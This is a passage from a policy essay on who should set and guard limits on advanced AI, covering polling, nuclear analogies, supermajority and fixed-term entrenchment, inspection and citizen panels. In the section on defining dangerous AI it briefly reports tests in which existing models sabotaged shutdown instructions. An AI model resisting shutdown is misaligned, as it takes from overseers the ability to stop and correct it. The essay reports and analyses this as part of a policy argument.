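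People are less sure who should control AI than whether it should be limited. In late 2025 the polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI. Its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or should be developed only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Asked who should decide, respondents most often chose international scientific organizations, government regulators and independent scientific organizations, with AI companies fourth. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) describes another poll from that year, which found little agreement about who should regulate AI.

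Many people may therefore want experts to decide, but that doesn't mean they support guardianship, because they could be asking for delegation that they can later withdraw. Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Gallup (2026) found that only 27 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. People don't seem to want Washington to regulate AI alone either, since only 16 percent of the AI Policy Institute's respondents would bar states from regulating it.

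None of these respondents had to give anything up for the caution they supported. Fewer than half of Americans approved of Hiroshima in the abstract, but in the Iran experiment most preferred a new nuclear strike when a story put American soldiers' lives at risk. Support for AI limits might fall in the same way if China pulled ahead or people lost their jobs because of a slowdown. The polls also don't show whether people would vote for limits that they couldn't later loosen. In binding votes on nuclear hazards, Californians rejected strict reactor rules in 1976, but Washington State's voters approved strict waste rules four years later.

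Protecting AI limits from voters wouldn't protect them from the president or industry, which are now the main sources of pressure against them. President Trump has opposed a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and companies' complaints helped to weaken his testing order.

### Is AI enough like a bomb?

Hatz's review found that nuclear comparisons can be useful even if AI is quite different. An argument for nearly permanent AI limits needs a closer match, because copying the insulation also makes its mistakes hard to correct.

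A strict rule on plutonium inconveniences few people because plutonium has few uses, whereas AI has many. The AI Policy Institute notes that abilities useful for discovering drugs may also make biological weapons easier to develop. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 83 percent of respondents thought that curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts. A badly drawn limit on AI could therefore do much more harm than an unnecessary rule about plutonium.

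The American government built the first atomic bombs itself, but private companies develop the most advanced AI, so a government that limits AI has to police businesses that can sue, lobby and move abroad. It also has to deal with copying, because a stolen or published model, unlike a stolen bomb, can spread to any number of computers.

The dangerous forms of AI are also hard to define. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could classify countries by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The Sanders and Casar plan would ban systems that can surpass human thinking and resist attempts to shut them down, but the AI Policy Institute points to tests in which existing models sabotaged shutdown instructions. It is unclear whether those models meet half of the definition or whether resistance counts only outside a test. Courts could spend years on that question while the technology changed.

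Experts also disagree about the size of the danger. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Scientists disagreed about nuclear policy too, but they agreed that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city. If experts are this divided about AI, the choice of who guards the limits may in effect decide the policy.

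People who favor firm limits reply that governments don't need to define every dangerous system, because they can monitor the chips that the largest training runs require. A data center that uses as much electricity as a city is also hard to hide completely. Governments can license the chips, or require hardware that can prove how someone is using it. They can also restrict access to a finished model or, as a last resort, cut off a data center's power.

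This is a good reply for the largest training runs. California's law already uses such a measure, covering models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. But engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a threshold that covers today's dangerous models may miss equally dangerous ones in a few years. A legislature could reasonably entrench a duty to accept inspections of large data centers, but entrenching the threshold that triggers them would be unwise.

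### Between guardians and simple majorities

A narrow ban would make only one or two prohibitions hard for a majority to repeal, such as a ban on building a system that its operators can't shut down, and leave everything else to ordinary politics. This limits the damage if the rule is mistaken. It also suits the moral argument, because voters can debate a single prohibition in public before they adopt it. However, the banned action is difficult to define, because a definition based on purpose, like the one in the Biological Weapons Convention, is hard to enforce, and a precise technical one may soon be obsolete.

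A supermajority rule would let elected representatives change the limit, but only with broad agreement. Under the usual view of American law, however, one Congress can't bind the next by an ordinary statute, so a simple majority could probably repeal a law that required a two-thirds vote for its own repeal. Reliably entrenching the limit in federal law would take a constitutional amendment, which needs approval from two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

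The rule could also let an ordinary majority tighten a limit but require a supermajority to loosen it. This fits the argument from irreversibility much better than freezing the limit, because it doesn't stop voters from asking for more safety. The select-agent program has something similar in practice, since officials can add a pathogen immediately but took nine years to remove *Brucella*. The danger, as that delay shows, is that rules would pile up, and a minority of legislators could protect an outdated one, perhaps because it kept competitors away from a company in their state.

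A fixed term would avoid some of these problems. For example, a treaty or constitutional clause could protect a limit for five years and then let an ordinary majority decide its future. Rivals would know how long the commitment would last, and voters would know when they could reconsider it. The safest version would continue the limit unless a majority voted to end it, as Indonesia and its partners proposed for the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995.

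Outside inspection makes violations of a rule harder to hide, which may matter more to a rival than the number of votes needed for repeal, though it doesn't make the rule harder to change. It also fits with majority control, because voters can't judge a limit without knowing whether companies obey it. The inspectors would need protection from the companies they inspect and from any president who wanted a favorable result. They would also need a duty to publish their findings, or the public would have to trust them as it once trusted the Atomic Energy Commission.

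Some findings would be dangerous to publish at once, such as a working method for getting a model to help build a weapon. Delayed disclosure would keep them secret for a set period and then release them unless an official gave specific reasons for waiting. Software security researchers already do something similar, often giving a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly. A general account of a failure could come out much sooner than the technical details. Details that would still help someone build a weapon years later should stay secret, but the public should still learn that officials made a mistake.

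Citizen panels address Dahl's complaint more directly, because they ask ordinary people to make the moral judgment after hearing the experts. Dahl's *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) proposed a "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand randomly chosen citizens who would spend about a year on one issue. The research on nuclear attitudes gives this some support, since better-informed people were less willing to use the weapons and a prompt to think about ethics changed many answers. But whoever chooses a panel's witnesses can sway it, and people who didn't serve on it may not accept its judgment.

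Ireland has combined a panel with a binding vote. Its constitution had restricted abortion since 1983, and only a referendum could change that. After politicians had avoided the subject for years, an assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens began studying it in 2016. The assembly recommended a change, and in 2018 about 66 percent of voters approved one. The rule stayed entrenched until the public had a well-informed chance to reconsider it. An AI panel would have a harder job because companies hold much of the evidence. It would need the power to demand documents, which the Cambridge board never had.
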